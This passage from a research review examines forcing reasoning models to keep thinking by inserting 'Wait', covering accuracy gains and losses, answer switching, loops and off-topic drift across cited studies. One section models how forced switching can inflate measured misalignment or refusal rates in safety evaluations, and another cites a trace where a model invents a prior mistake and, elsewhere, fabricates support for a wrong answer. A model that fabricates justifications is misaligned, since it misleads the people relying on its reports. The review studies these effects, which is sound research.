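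In the middle column, the reward nearly triples and then falls as variance increases, although the centre of the answers stays the same. It peaks at a variance of 8, where the sum is $9 = 3^2$. In the right-hand column, adding variance only lowers the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy as evidence that forcing acts this way. Entropy is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. After each inserted "Wait", they sampled several answers from the trace so far. On GSM-8K, average entropy rose from 0.23 at the natural stop to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 at 16,109 tokens as accuracy fell.

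These measurements show that the model's output becomes less predictable under heavy forcing, but they are much weaker evidence that added variance caused the early gain.

One problem is that the entropy figures probably count differences in how the model words an answer as well as differences in the answer itself. At 16,109 tokens on MATH-500, the model was still right 78.3% of the time. For the average entropy to reach 3.0, the other 21.7% of responses would have to be spread evenly over about 90,000 different wrong answers if the unit is nats, or about 1,300 if it is bits. The measure also takes one trace at a time, whereas the formula covers every answer the model might give to a question. Two traces that lead firmly to different answers would each have an entropy near zero.

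The voting result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Voting over natural traces gave the right answer on about 92% of GSM-8K problems, so the right answer was already the model's most common one on those problems. They correspond to the right-hand column of the table, where more variance lowers accuracy. For overall accuracy to rise five points, gains on the remaining 8% of problems would have to exceed losses on the other 92% by five points. Answers to word problems also get no partial credit for being close, and random variation over whole numbers would rarely land on the right one. Variation that corrects 5% of a test is therefore hard to distinguish from better reasoning.

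A simpler account, in which the model checks its work, gives the same curve. Suppose the model has answered 82 of 100 problems correctly at the natural stop. The first cue prompts a check that fixes seven slips, and every cue, including the first, turns 1% of the previously correct answers wrong. Accuracy is then about 88% after one cue and 73% after twenty. Entropy would also rise if the new wrong answers differed from one another. In this account, the early gain comes from real corrections, and the later decline has a separate cause.

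Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by adding variance without adding reasoning, for example by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. A similar gain at the natural length would make the variance explanation much stronger. Researchers could also compare questions, since under the variance explanation accuracy should rise only where the model's usual answer is wrong. The rise and fall in accuracy are well supported in these small models, but the variance explanation is still only a hypothesis.

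### Losses without an initial gain

Aghajohari and colleagues tested forced continuation on three distilled R1 models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter one that Ghosal and colleagues had used. They cut each response at the first sign that the model was finalising its answer, appended "Wait" and had the model continue, up to 20 times within a limit of 32,000 tokens. They averaged accuracy over 128 responses per problem, which keeps the sampling error on a 30-problem test below one percentage point. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without forcing and then with it. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems graded with hidden tests.

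| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 19.2 → 17.7 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

The two smaller models lost accuracy on all four tests, most of all on competition mathematics. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gained slightly on three of them. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that forcing doesn't suit reasoning models of this family, but their conclusion fits the two smaller models better than the largest.

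Aghajohari and colleagues also varied the number of forced continuations for the smallest model on AIME 2024. As the number rose to 20, the average trace grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 and accuracy fell steadily. This conflicts with the initial rise that Ghosal and colleagues report for the same model on the same 30 problems. At this model's accuracy, a score based on one response per problem has a standard deviation of about eight points, so an early rise of a few points could be noise unless Ghosal and colleagues averaged many responses. The steady fall is more reliable because Aghajohari and colleagues did average many responses.

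Aghajohari and colleagues traced one geometry problem through repeated forced continuations. The model first answered 113, which is correct, and gave the same answer after the first and second continuations. After the third, it reopened steps it had already settled, began working with a different length in the figure, and answered 15. The researchers attribute the losses in accuracy to this pattern, in which the added tokens overwrite useful work instead of extending it. One example can't show how common the pattern is, and average accuracy doesn't show answers that change and then change back.

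More reasoning did help the same models when it was produced differently. Aghajohari and colleagues propose a method called Delethink, in which the model reasons in chunks of a few thousand tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes most of the earlier reasoning and restarts the model with the question and the last part of the trace. The model still decides when to finish. Without further training, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 37.2% for the smallest model and from 54.4% to 64.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

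Delethink gives the model more room to continue an unfinished trace, while forced continuation extends one the model has already finished. The comparison between them isn't exact, because Delethink also changes the context available to the model, and the two methods add tokens differently.

Forcing also gave poor results in other studies. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) forced models to keep reasoning about translations, and 55 of 64 scores fell. This may be because translations contain fewer clear errors that a second look could catch than calculations do. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forcing left the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model unchanged and sometimes lowered that of a 70-billion-parameter one. The better results of the 14-billion-parameter model in the table therefore don't show that size alone protects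 a model from losing accuracy.

### Models that stopped too early

If forced continuation hurts accuracy because the model had already finished reasoning, it should work better when something has made the model stop too soon. Two studies from 2026 made models stop too soon, one by changing the prompt and the other by changing the training.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models identified the plays as irrelevant but still produced shorter reasoning traces. Qwen3.5-27B's average trace shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemma 4 31B's shrank from 9,240 tokens to 6,252, and its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.0%.

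Other measurements suggest that the models stopped checking their answers too early. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner when the plays came before the problem, but the part of the trace after that answer was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model regenerate them. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% when the prompt contained only the problem. The earlier reasoning was the same in both cases, so the difference in the prompt made the model more likely to stop.

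They then appended one cue to the shortened olympiad traces: "Wait, let's check everything again." In one condition they left the plays in the prompt, and in the other they removed the plays before the model continued.

| | Shortened trace | One cue, plays kept | One cue, plays removed | Natural trace without plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, accuracy | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tokens | 6,252 | 8,058 | 10,301 | 9,240 |
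| Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, tokens | 16,415 | 18,191 | 19,865 | 28,771 |

Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but only one gain is large. Without the plays, Gemma recovered 4.8 of the 5.7 points it had lost, and its extended traces came close to its natural ones in both length and accuracy. The other three gains are each three to six problems out of 400, which could be chance. The large gain could come from the change in prompt or the change in length, because removing the plays changed both. The cue also includes a request for a full check, which "Wait" alone does not.

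With the plays still in place, Rodionov and colleagues instructed the models to reason with maximum effort and stress-test their logic. For Gemma and Qwen, this worked slightly better than the forced check and used fewer tokens. Gemma scored 70.9% with 7,198 tokens, and Qwen scored 70.5% with 15,960. The same instruction lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 64.0% to 61.8%.

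Zavidnyi and colleagues studied models that had learned to stop early. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, cutting off every attempt at 4,096 tokens and scoring unfinished attempts as zero. Before this training, the model never finished an AIME problem within that limit. Afterwards it finished most of them, and it kept writing short traces even with a higher limit. With 64,000 tokens available, the original model averaged about 27,300 tokens on AIME problems and scored 78%, while the trained model averaged about 5,000 and scored 48%.

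If the trained model had only learned to stop too soon, forcing should have recovered much of the accuracy gap between it and the original model. Zavidnyi and colleagues reopened its finished traces with "Wait" up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, accuracy on AIME didn't change. The trained model had been about nine points behind the original on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and forcing raised its accuracy by 2.7 and 5.0 points respectively. They conclude that the training had compressed the model's reasoning as well as teaching it to stop early.

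The AIME result supports that conclusion only weakly, because the cues added little text. The trained model's traces were more than 22,000 tokens shorter than the original's, and four cues added only about 2,600. That is roughly 650 tokens per cue, enough to recheck an answer but perhaps not to try a new approach. In the example that Zavidnyi and colleagues print, the model writes after a cue that it has already checked the result twice, then confirms it again. A minimum length of 20,000 tokens would have better tested whether the trained model could still make use of a longer trace.

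Under the original 4,096-token limit, forcing lowered accuracy by 36 points on AIME and 51 on GPQA Diamond, presumably because the added checks left too little room to finish an answer. Accuracy under forcing therefore depends on the total token limit as well as the number of cues.

In another experiment from the same study, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained two copies of the original model on its own correct solutions, with reasoning traces of similar length, all at most about 4,000 tokens. One copy learned from traces that had ended naturally, and the other from longer traces that the researchers had cut at 4,096 tokens and followed with a forced answer. With 64,000 tokens available, the copy trained on natural traces scored 83.0% on AIME and the copy trained on cut traces scored 40.4%, compared with 78.8% for the original model.

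### What separates gains from losses

Forcing raises accuracy when it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If a model is right with probability $a$ when it first stops, and forcing fixes a fraction $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $g$ of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,g$$

Published averages give only $\Delta$, but this sets lower limits on the two fractions. On GSM-8K, the early gain of 5.1 points means that forcing had corrected at least 29% of the wrong answers. By 16,000 tokens, there was a net loss of 11.9 points, so forcing had made at least 14% of the right answers wrong. The same small model lost 4.7 points on AIME 2024, so forcing made at least 16% of its right answers wrong on that test.

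A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain. The small model got about 71% of AIME 2024 problems wrong, so it had far more errors to fix than on GSM-8K, yet forcing still lowered its score. The likely reason is that it made different kinds of errors on the two tests. When it answers a school word problem in 385 tokens, it has probably done little checking, and some of its mistakes are slips it can find by looking again. It has usually checked already by the time it has spent 17,000 tokens on a competition problem, and if its answer is still wrong, it may not be able to solve the problem.

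The results for this model fit that pattern. Forcing improved its accuracy by at most 5.1 points on a test where its natural traces averaged 385 tokens, and by at most 1.5 points on one where they averaged 2,657. Aghajohari and colleagues found only losses on a third test, where natural traces averaged about 17,000 tokens. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests differ in difficulty as well as trace length.

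The number of cues also affects accuracy. The model catches most of the errors it can find on its first check. With each later cue it catches fewer, but it may still change any correct answer to a wrong one. Accuracy gains therefore appear with the first few cues, and large losses appear with many.

A model that stops early won't necessarily gain from forced continuation either, because it must also be able to use the extra room to reason. Gemma could use it once the distracting text was gone, because its underlying ability hadn't changed. The model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained used little of the extra room, and gained nothing on the test where long reasoning had helped the original model most.

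## What models write after they are made to continue

The same change in accuracy can come from very different text, so finding out what a model did requires reading its traces. A model that gains one right answer on a 30-problem test may have fixed one mistake and copied out its other 29 solutions, or it may have changed half its answers, some for better and some for worse, for a net gain of one.

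Researchers who have read forced traces describe four behaviors. The model doubts or rechecks a conclusion it has already reached (second-guessing), changes its answer between stopping points (answer switching), repeats itself without adding anything (loops), or writes text no longer relevant to the question (off-topic drift). Most of these behaviors also occur in natural traces, so it matters how much forcing increases each one.

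### Second-guessing

The easiest way to find second-guessing is to search for the words that introduce it. Dang and colleagues used "Wait" and "But" for English traces and five similar expressions for Chinese ones. "But" also marks ordinary contrasts, so this method overcounts second-guessing. Forced traces add a worse problem, because the experimenter wrote some of the "Wait"s. Ten inserted cues add ten matches even if the model's own text contains no second-guessing, so a fair count has to exclude inserted text.

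A second language model can label the traces instead. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 natural responses from 15 small open models for nine behaviours. Two of these cover most second-guessing: self-correction, where the model revises an earlier step or claim, and uncertainty acknowledgment, where it expresses doubt or confusion. On a sample of 600 responses, GPT-4o's agreement with other judge models on self-correction ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer while labelling, which may have affected what it counted as a correction.

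Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) print one forced trace at length in *SAFECHAIN*. They replaced the end-of-thinking token up to ten times, stopping sooner if the trace reached 10,000 tokens. The model, a distilled R1 with 8 billion parameters, was asked for home recipes for an incendiary weapon. Early in the trace, it decides to give no recipes. Paragraph after paragraph then opens with "Wait" or "Let me think again" and returns to the same decision. Four times, the model proposes to correct an "initial response" about chemicals, although it had written only reasoning that mentioned some, not a response. It seems to have invented a mistake for "Wait" to refer to.

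Reasoning models often second-guess themselves without being forced to continue. Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses, depending on the test, and in 3% to 15% of responses from comparable models without reasoning training. For uncertainty, the ranges were 25% to 85% for the reasoning models and 4% to 28% for the others.

In natural traces, self-correction is associated with correct answers much more strongly than expressed uncertainty is. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces of the same problem. Traces with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without one, while traces that expressed uncertainty were right about as often as those that didn't. An inserted "Wait" adds an expression of doubt, but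 a correction follows only sometimes. Forcing therefore adds more of something reasoning models already do, but in a form that is less likely to be useful.

### Answer switching

In a forced run, the experimenter can check whether the model switches answers by recording its answer each time it would have stopped and comparing each answer with the previous one. A natural trace stops only once, so the experimenter has to find the intermediate answers in the text.

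Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tracked five models' answers from one cue to the next on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For s1, Wu used outputs published by the s1 project, with up to seven cues. The other four models were DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and a distilled R1 model with 32 billion. Wu ran these through an interface with two cues each, appending "Wait" to each finished output and sending the whole exchange back. The four models therefore continued after a completed answer rather than at the end of a reasoning block, and the two Qwen2.5 models had no reasoning training.

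With greedy decoding (temperature 0), s1 kept the same answer on most problems throughout. Its accuracy hardly changed before the fourth cue, although between the first and second cues it lost one correct answer and gained another. Accuracy then rose at the fourth cue and fell at the fifth because s1 kept switching between a right and a wrong answer to a single problem. Each problem on this test is worth 3.3 points, so that one answer accounts for most of the instability visible on a plot. Because decoding was greedy, the switching came from the lengthening context and not from random sampling.

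The other four models were about as steady at temperature 0. Two of them kept all their right answers and changed a few wrong answers to other wrong answers. The distilled R1 model alternated between right and wrong answers on one problem. Qwen2.5-72B changed one right answer to a wrong one after the first cue, then corrected it and solved two more problems after the second.

Wu then repeated the experiment at temperature 0.7 and averaged the results over three runs. The DeepSeek-V3 average uses only two runs because the model produced nonsense in the other. All figures are percentages of attempts.

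| Model | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 cues | Same answer after first cue | Same answer after second cue | Same response, word for word, after second cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3, 30.0, 30.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3, 14.4, 15.6 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6, 16.7, 18.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 1.1 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 77.8, 77.8, 77.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 55.6 |

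The models kept between 70% and 98.9% of their answers after the first cue. The small change in accuracy hides how many answers changed. Converting the percentages back into attempts shows that Qwen2.5-72B changed 27 of its 90 answers and gained one right answer. Across all four models, 50 of 330 answers changed, for a net gain of three right answers. Accuracy also does not reflect changes from one wrong answer to another.

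The distilled R1 model, the only one of the four trained to reason in the way this technique assumes, changed one answer in 90 after the first cue. Its accuracy stayed the same, so it must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Wu concludes that appending "Wait" is inefficient and doesn't guarantee improvement, since nobody can tell from the outputs when to stop adding cues. Wu also lowered the maximum length for s1 and three of the other models, and accuracy fell in all of them. Wu attributes most of the rising accuracy curve that made budget forcing well known to truncation, and little of it to the added cues.

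On factual questions, a model can also switch from giving an answer to declining to give one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports on five models that were made to continue with "Wait", under a prompt that let them reply that they didn't know. In one, a distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers to short factual questions fell by more than 12 percentage points as the average trace grew from 530 tokens to 1,580. In 88.8% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the right one. The other four models showed no such reduction.

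Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-20b, without any forcing, had the opposite effect. On the same set of questions, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at higher effort were on questions the model had declined at lower effort. In one trace, the model moves from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which is the wrong date, and in between it refers to a CV and a list of award holders that it could not consult.

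The eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The model didn't necessarily settle on it sooner, because traces grew more than eightfold on average. If these traces grew as much, 17.2% of a long trace is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a short one. The clearer change is that, at high effort, more than four-fifths of the trace comes after the wrong answer first appears, and the model keeps returning to that answer with invented support. Longer reasoning can thus lead a model to abandon a wrong answer or to reinforce it. Since the two results come from different models and different ways of adding length, they can't show which effect forcing would have in gpt-oss-20b.

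In natural traces, models seldom change an answer once they have stated it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they reviewed. The paper counts each stretch of text between two such answers as one reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

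Some researchers have argued that reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing, and others that it is superficial. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe both views and treat the results of Kang and colleagues as reconciling them, because examples of reflection in the training data improved models' first answers even though reflection rarely changed an answer later. Reflection after the first answer still gave a small gain. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

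Models keep their answers at similar rates in natural and forced reasoning, in over 90% of natural reflections and after 70% to 98.9% of first cues. The natural rate comes from comparing any two mentions of an answer, and the forced rate from comparing finished responses, so the two aren't equivalent. But there is little sign that a cue makes a reasoning model much more likely to switch answers than its own rechecking does. Forcing mainly adds opportunities to switch. In the sample that people checked, a natural trace stated about four candidate answers, which leaves room for about three switches, and an experimenter can add ten more opportunities.

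Natural traces contain many changes of approach, as distinct from changes of answer. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) split a DeepSeek-R1 trace into 74 lines of thought of around 150 tokens each. All six models they examined abandoned some lines of thought after a very short passage, and did so more often on harder problems and in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. A model that already changes direction too often may not benefit from further prompting. When the researchers inserted a prompt to pursue the abandoned idea at every change of direction, up to three times per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 20.0% without the prompt.

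The score rose to 36.7% when the same prompt was inserted only where a scoring model rated the abandoned idea as promising. That gain may depend heavily on the rating threshold. On AIME 2024, the method scored 40.0% at a threshold of 0.70 but 30.0% at 0.69 or 0.71, barely above the 28.9% the model reached by itself.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues on cases where further reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of these cases, the model explicitly reconsidered before it abandoned its approach. Models also abandoned approaches more often as the number of tokens grew. A continuation cue supplies the reconsideration that came first in most of these cases.

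Reasoning models are also better at recovering from mistakes on some tasks, and forced continuation is meant to extend this benefit. Nyandwi and colleagues define a recovery rate as the share of right answers among responses that contain at least one labelled failure, such as an invalid inference. On MATH-500 it was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for comparable models without reasoning training. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. These figures overstate recovery somewhat, because the labelled failures include lucky guesses, where the model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, and these count as recoveries even though the model fixed nothing.

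### What switching does to a measured rate

Switching matters more for alignment-relevant behaviour than for mathematics, because many safety outcomes have only two values. A random change to a wrong AIME answer almost always gives another wrong answer, but a refusal can only become compliance. Every switch therefore changes the score, and when the behaviour is rare, far more switches add it than remove it.

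Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are misaligned, and that forced continuation flips 10% of all answers at random, whichever kind they are. Of 1,000 answers, 50 start out misaligned and 950 aligned. Five of the 50 flip to aligned and 95 of the 950 flip to misaligned, which leaves $50 - 5 + 95 = 140$. The measured rate rises from 5% to 14%, although the model is no more inclined towards misaligned answers than towards aligned ones when it switches. In general, with a starting rate $m$ and a flip probability $q$,

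$$m' = m(1-q) + (1-m)\,q = m + q\,(1-2m)$$

Random switching moves the refusal rate towards 50%, so a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests would appear to become less safe, and one that refuses 5% would appear to become safer.

Repeated cues compound the effect. If each cue flips answers independently with probability $q$, the rate after $k$ cues is

$$m_k = \tfrac{1}{2} - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - m\right)(1-2q)^k$$

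The table starts from a misaligned rate of 5%.

| Answers flipped by each cue | After 1 cue | After 5 cues | After 10 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 13.3% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 35.3% | 45.2% |

The rate in the upper row is close to that of Wu's distilled R1 model, which changed 1.1% of its answers after the first cue and 2.2% after the second. Even so few changes would quadruple a 5% rate over ten cues if every change were between an aligned and a misaligned answer.

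This calculation depends on what "at random" means. If a cue made the model redo a tenth of its answers from scratch, and 5% of the new answers were still misaligned, the overall rate would stay at 5%. The inflation appears only when the model switches away from its first answer, whatever that was. A word that suggests a mistake could plausibly cause this, since it implies that the answer is wrong without indicating what would be right. Wu's results suggest that reasoning models usually keep their answers to mathematics problems despite such a cue. How reliably they keep to a refusal has to be measured directly.

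The final rate of misaligned answers can't distinguish random switching from a real push towards misalignment. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers start out misaligned, and the cue flips 10% of the aligned answers and none of the misaligned ones. The rate then rises to 14.5%, almost the same as the 14% expected if 10% of all answers flipped at random. About five of the 50 misaligned answers should flip back if the switching is random, but none should if the push goes one way. Researchers therefore need to record each answer before and after forcing, and compare the fraction that flipped in each group. Raw counts would mislead them, because 95 flips towards misalignment and 5 away from it look like a strong push even when both groups flipped at the same 10% rate.

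They also need enough misaligned answers to start with. If each answer had a 10% chance of flipping at random, 50 misaligned answers would all stay misaligned only about 0.5% of the time, so seeing no reversals would be strong evidence that answers shift in only one direction. With five misaligned answers, chance alone would produce no reversals 59% of the time.

### Loops

Loops are easier to detect than second-guessing because software can search for repeated text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if it contains the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

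Neither rule detects when a model says the same thing in new words. To detect this, Duan and colleagues grouped a trace's sentences by the model's internal activations and looked for sentences that kept falling into the same few groups. They found that models start repeating meaning before they start repeating text. The trace that Jiang and colleagues print returns four times to the imagined first response. This looks like repetition of meaning, and a search for repeated 30-grams would probably miss it.

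Wu measured a behaviour related to the loops that Muennighoff and colleagues warned about. After the second cue, the models repeated their previous response word for word in 1.1% to 86.7% of attempts. These figures exclude near-copies, even those with only one word changed. DeepSeek-V3 often began with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution, which Wu calls fake reflection. Counting second-guessing keywords would misclassify such a response as a recheck.

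Wu tried to reduce the repetition by raising the temperature to about 2, the highest setting available. Word-for-word repetition fell to 3.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and to zero for the two Qwen2.5 models, but the Qwen2.5 models' initial accuracy dropped to 1.7% or less. The distilled R1 model kept most of its accuracy but still repeated itself in 46.7% of attempts. Penalising frequent tokens didn't help much either, because the models were copying whole responses rather than single sentences.

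Natural traces also loop, though the rate depends heavily on the temperature. Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 responses per problem from nine open reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025. At temperature 0, a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and its 32-billion-parameter counterpart in 37%. Harder problems produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% to easy ones. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

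Pipis and colleagues attribute loops partly to a kind of risk aversion that models acquire in training. Suppose the right next step is hard to learn, so the model can't distinguish it from $n-1$ other plausible steps, while an easy step, such as restating a known fact, is always available. If the training data takes the easy step with probability $p$, the model learns to give that step probability $p$ and each hard step only $(1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the easy step gets 30% and each hard one 14%. A model that always picks the most probable step will restate the fact, return to much the same position, and restate it again. Each repetition makes the next more likely. A higher temperature lets the model escape the loop but doesn't teach it which step is right.

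A distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62.0% of items in LoopBench, a set of 700 calculations and puzzles that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops. It looped on only two of 30 AIME 2025 problems (6.7%). Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The distilled model had them on 44.9% of LoopBench items, while no model without reasoning training exceeded 2.9%. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had them on 0.3% of items with thinking switched on. Many forcing experiments use distilled R1 models, so they may have found more repetition than the same procedure would cause in stronger systems.

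Duan and colleagues also compared 50 looping samples with 50 others and found that sentence-opening words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before a loop began. In their account, a model that can't reach a solution keeps retrying instead of stopping, and its attention then concentrates on these words, which keeps it in the loop. If they are right, an experimenter who repeatedly inserts "Wait" is adding something that contributes to loops. But the evidence is a correlation, and being stuck could produce both the words and the loop.

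A model that has finished its work and can't stop also has few new steps to take, so forced continuation can leave it in a similar position. This may explain why Wu's distilled R1 model copied its response in 55.6% of attempts at temperature 0.7, even though that is near the temperatures at which Pipis and colleagues found that natural looping had mostly gone. The two results measure different things, because a response copied once would fall far short of the 20 repetitions that count as looping.

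Sentence-level loops thus also occur in natural traces. Forcing may make them more frequent, but none of these researchers ran the same detector on forced and natural traces from one model. Copying out an entire finished response looks more specific to forcing, because a model that is free to stop would normally do so once the response was finished.

### Off-topic drift

There is no established method for detecting drift into irrelevant text. A search can easily find repeated text, but irrelevant text can be fluent, varied and new, so recognising it requires judging what the question needed. The evidence of drift so far is almost all single examples.

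Jiang and colleagues give the clearest example, illustrating their forcing procedure with the question "How are you?" Without forcing, the model writes that it should reply in a friendly way and offers its help. When they insert "Wait", it adds that it should mention being just a program and remind the user that it is there to help. Further cues produce a remark about keeping the tone warm. At the end, the model comments that this is "an imaginary conversation" and repeats its offer of help. The question needed none of these additions, but each cue forced the model to write something more.

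In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) print several examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained on 525 long reasoning traces. In one, the model correctly calculates that a flock of chickens needs 20 cups of feed at the last meal of the day. It then discusses what "meal" and "final meal" mean in English, divides the 20 cups by three, and answers 6.67. In another, it switches from English to Chinese mid-sentence and continues in a mixture of the two. In a third, it repeats the same subtraction over and over, which is more a loop than drift.

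Tarunokusumo and Cunha didn't count how often these behaviors occurred, only how often generations were incomplete, meaning that a passage of reasoning or the final answer broke off before it was finished. With one 256-token passage of reasoning per problem, 75.0% of the trained model's passages and answers were incomplete, and with 16 passages separated by "Wait" the figure was 85.3%. Without the per-passage limit it was 1.4%. The 256-token limit therefore caused most of the incompleteness, which makes the count a poor measure of drift. They note that every redundant response was also incomplete, so the count gives an upper bound on redundancy, but one too high to rule out much. It gives no bound on language mixing or irrelevant reasoning.

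They blame the problems on training a small model with long traces. If so, forcing exposed a weakness the model already had. Natural traces support this for language mixing, which Hu and colleagues describe as one of the faults DeepSeek found in a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without forced continuation. There are no comparable counts of irrelevant reasoning in forced and natural traces, so it is not yet known how much forcing adds.

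The remarks in the "How are you?" example are different because they are a direct result of forcing the model to continue. The model was ready to stop after two sentences, before it had made any of them. A judge that flagged any statement about the model's own nature would flag only the forced run, although both runs end by offering the user the same help.

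## Which part of the intervention changes the answer

Forced continuation keeps the model from stopping, inserts a word the model didn't generate, and adds tokens to the trace. Any of these could change the answer, and an experiment that always does all three can't show which one did. Several studies have varied them separately.

### Blocking a stop with and without a cue

Muennighoff and colleagues blocked two stops per question in s1-32B and varied what they inserted. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

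| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Two blocked stops, no cue | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Two blocked stops, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Two blocked stops, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Two blocked stops, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Without a cue, the extra reasoning lowered this model's accuracy on two tests and left it unchanged on the third, so any benefit depended on the inserted word. This may be because blocking the end-of-thinking token when it is almost certain leaves only tokens that the model gave very low probability, while a cue provides a familiar opening to continue from.

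Most of these differences come from very few questions. "Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME problem, and all three cues tied on GPQA Diamond, four questions above the unforced model. The largest difference is on MATH-500, where the model lost 14 questions without a cue. Chance could plausibly explain that loss only if the two runs differed on more than about 50 of the 500 questions. Reliably detecting a three-point difference between two cues at 60% accuracy would take about 4,200 responses per cue, or 21 for each GPQA Diamond question.

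The unforced scores in the table are slightly higher than the 92.6% on MATH-500 and 56.6% on GPQA that Muennighoff and colleagues report for the model without budget forcing. They match the model's scores when its thinking is capped at about 30,000 tokens, which makes it give its best guess if it is stuck in a loop. Truncation, rather than "Wait", therefore seems to account for all of the MATH-500 gain from budget forcing and a third of the GPQA gain.

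s1-32B is also only one model, and its ranking of cues may not hold for another. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, whose results for budget forcing were mixed, also ask in their study for the 2026 ICLR conference whether other keywords can replace "Wait" and whether the technique works in models without reasoning training.

### The word without the blocked stop

Inserting "Wait" in the middle of a trace, when the model isn't trying to stop, isolates the effect of the word from the effect of preventing the model from stopping. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* did this on 326 logic problems that all its models had solved. The researchers altered each trace at one point, then had the model continue with or without "Wait" after the alteration. They measured the share of problems on which at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer.

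The effect of "Wait" depended on what came before it. After the opening of a reasoning trace on an unrelated topic, "Wait" raised the score by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration came a tenth of the way through the trace, and by 6.7 points when it came nine tenths of the way through. After a wrong step or a false fact, it added about one point at most, probably because the models usually recovered from those errors without it. After a correct step written by another model, it changed the score by between −0.04 and 0.57 points.

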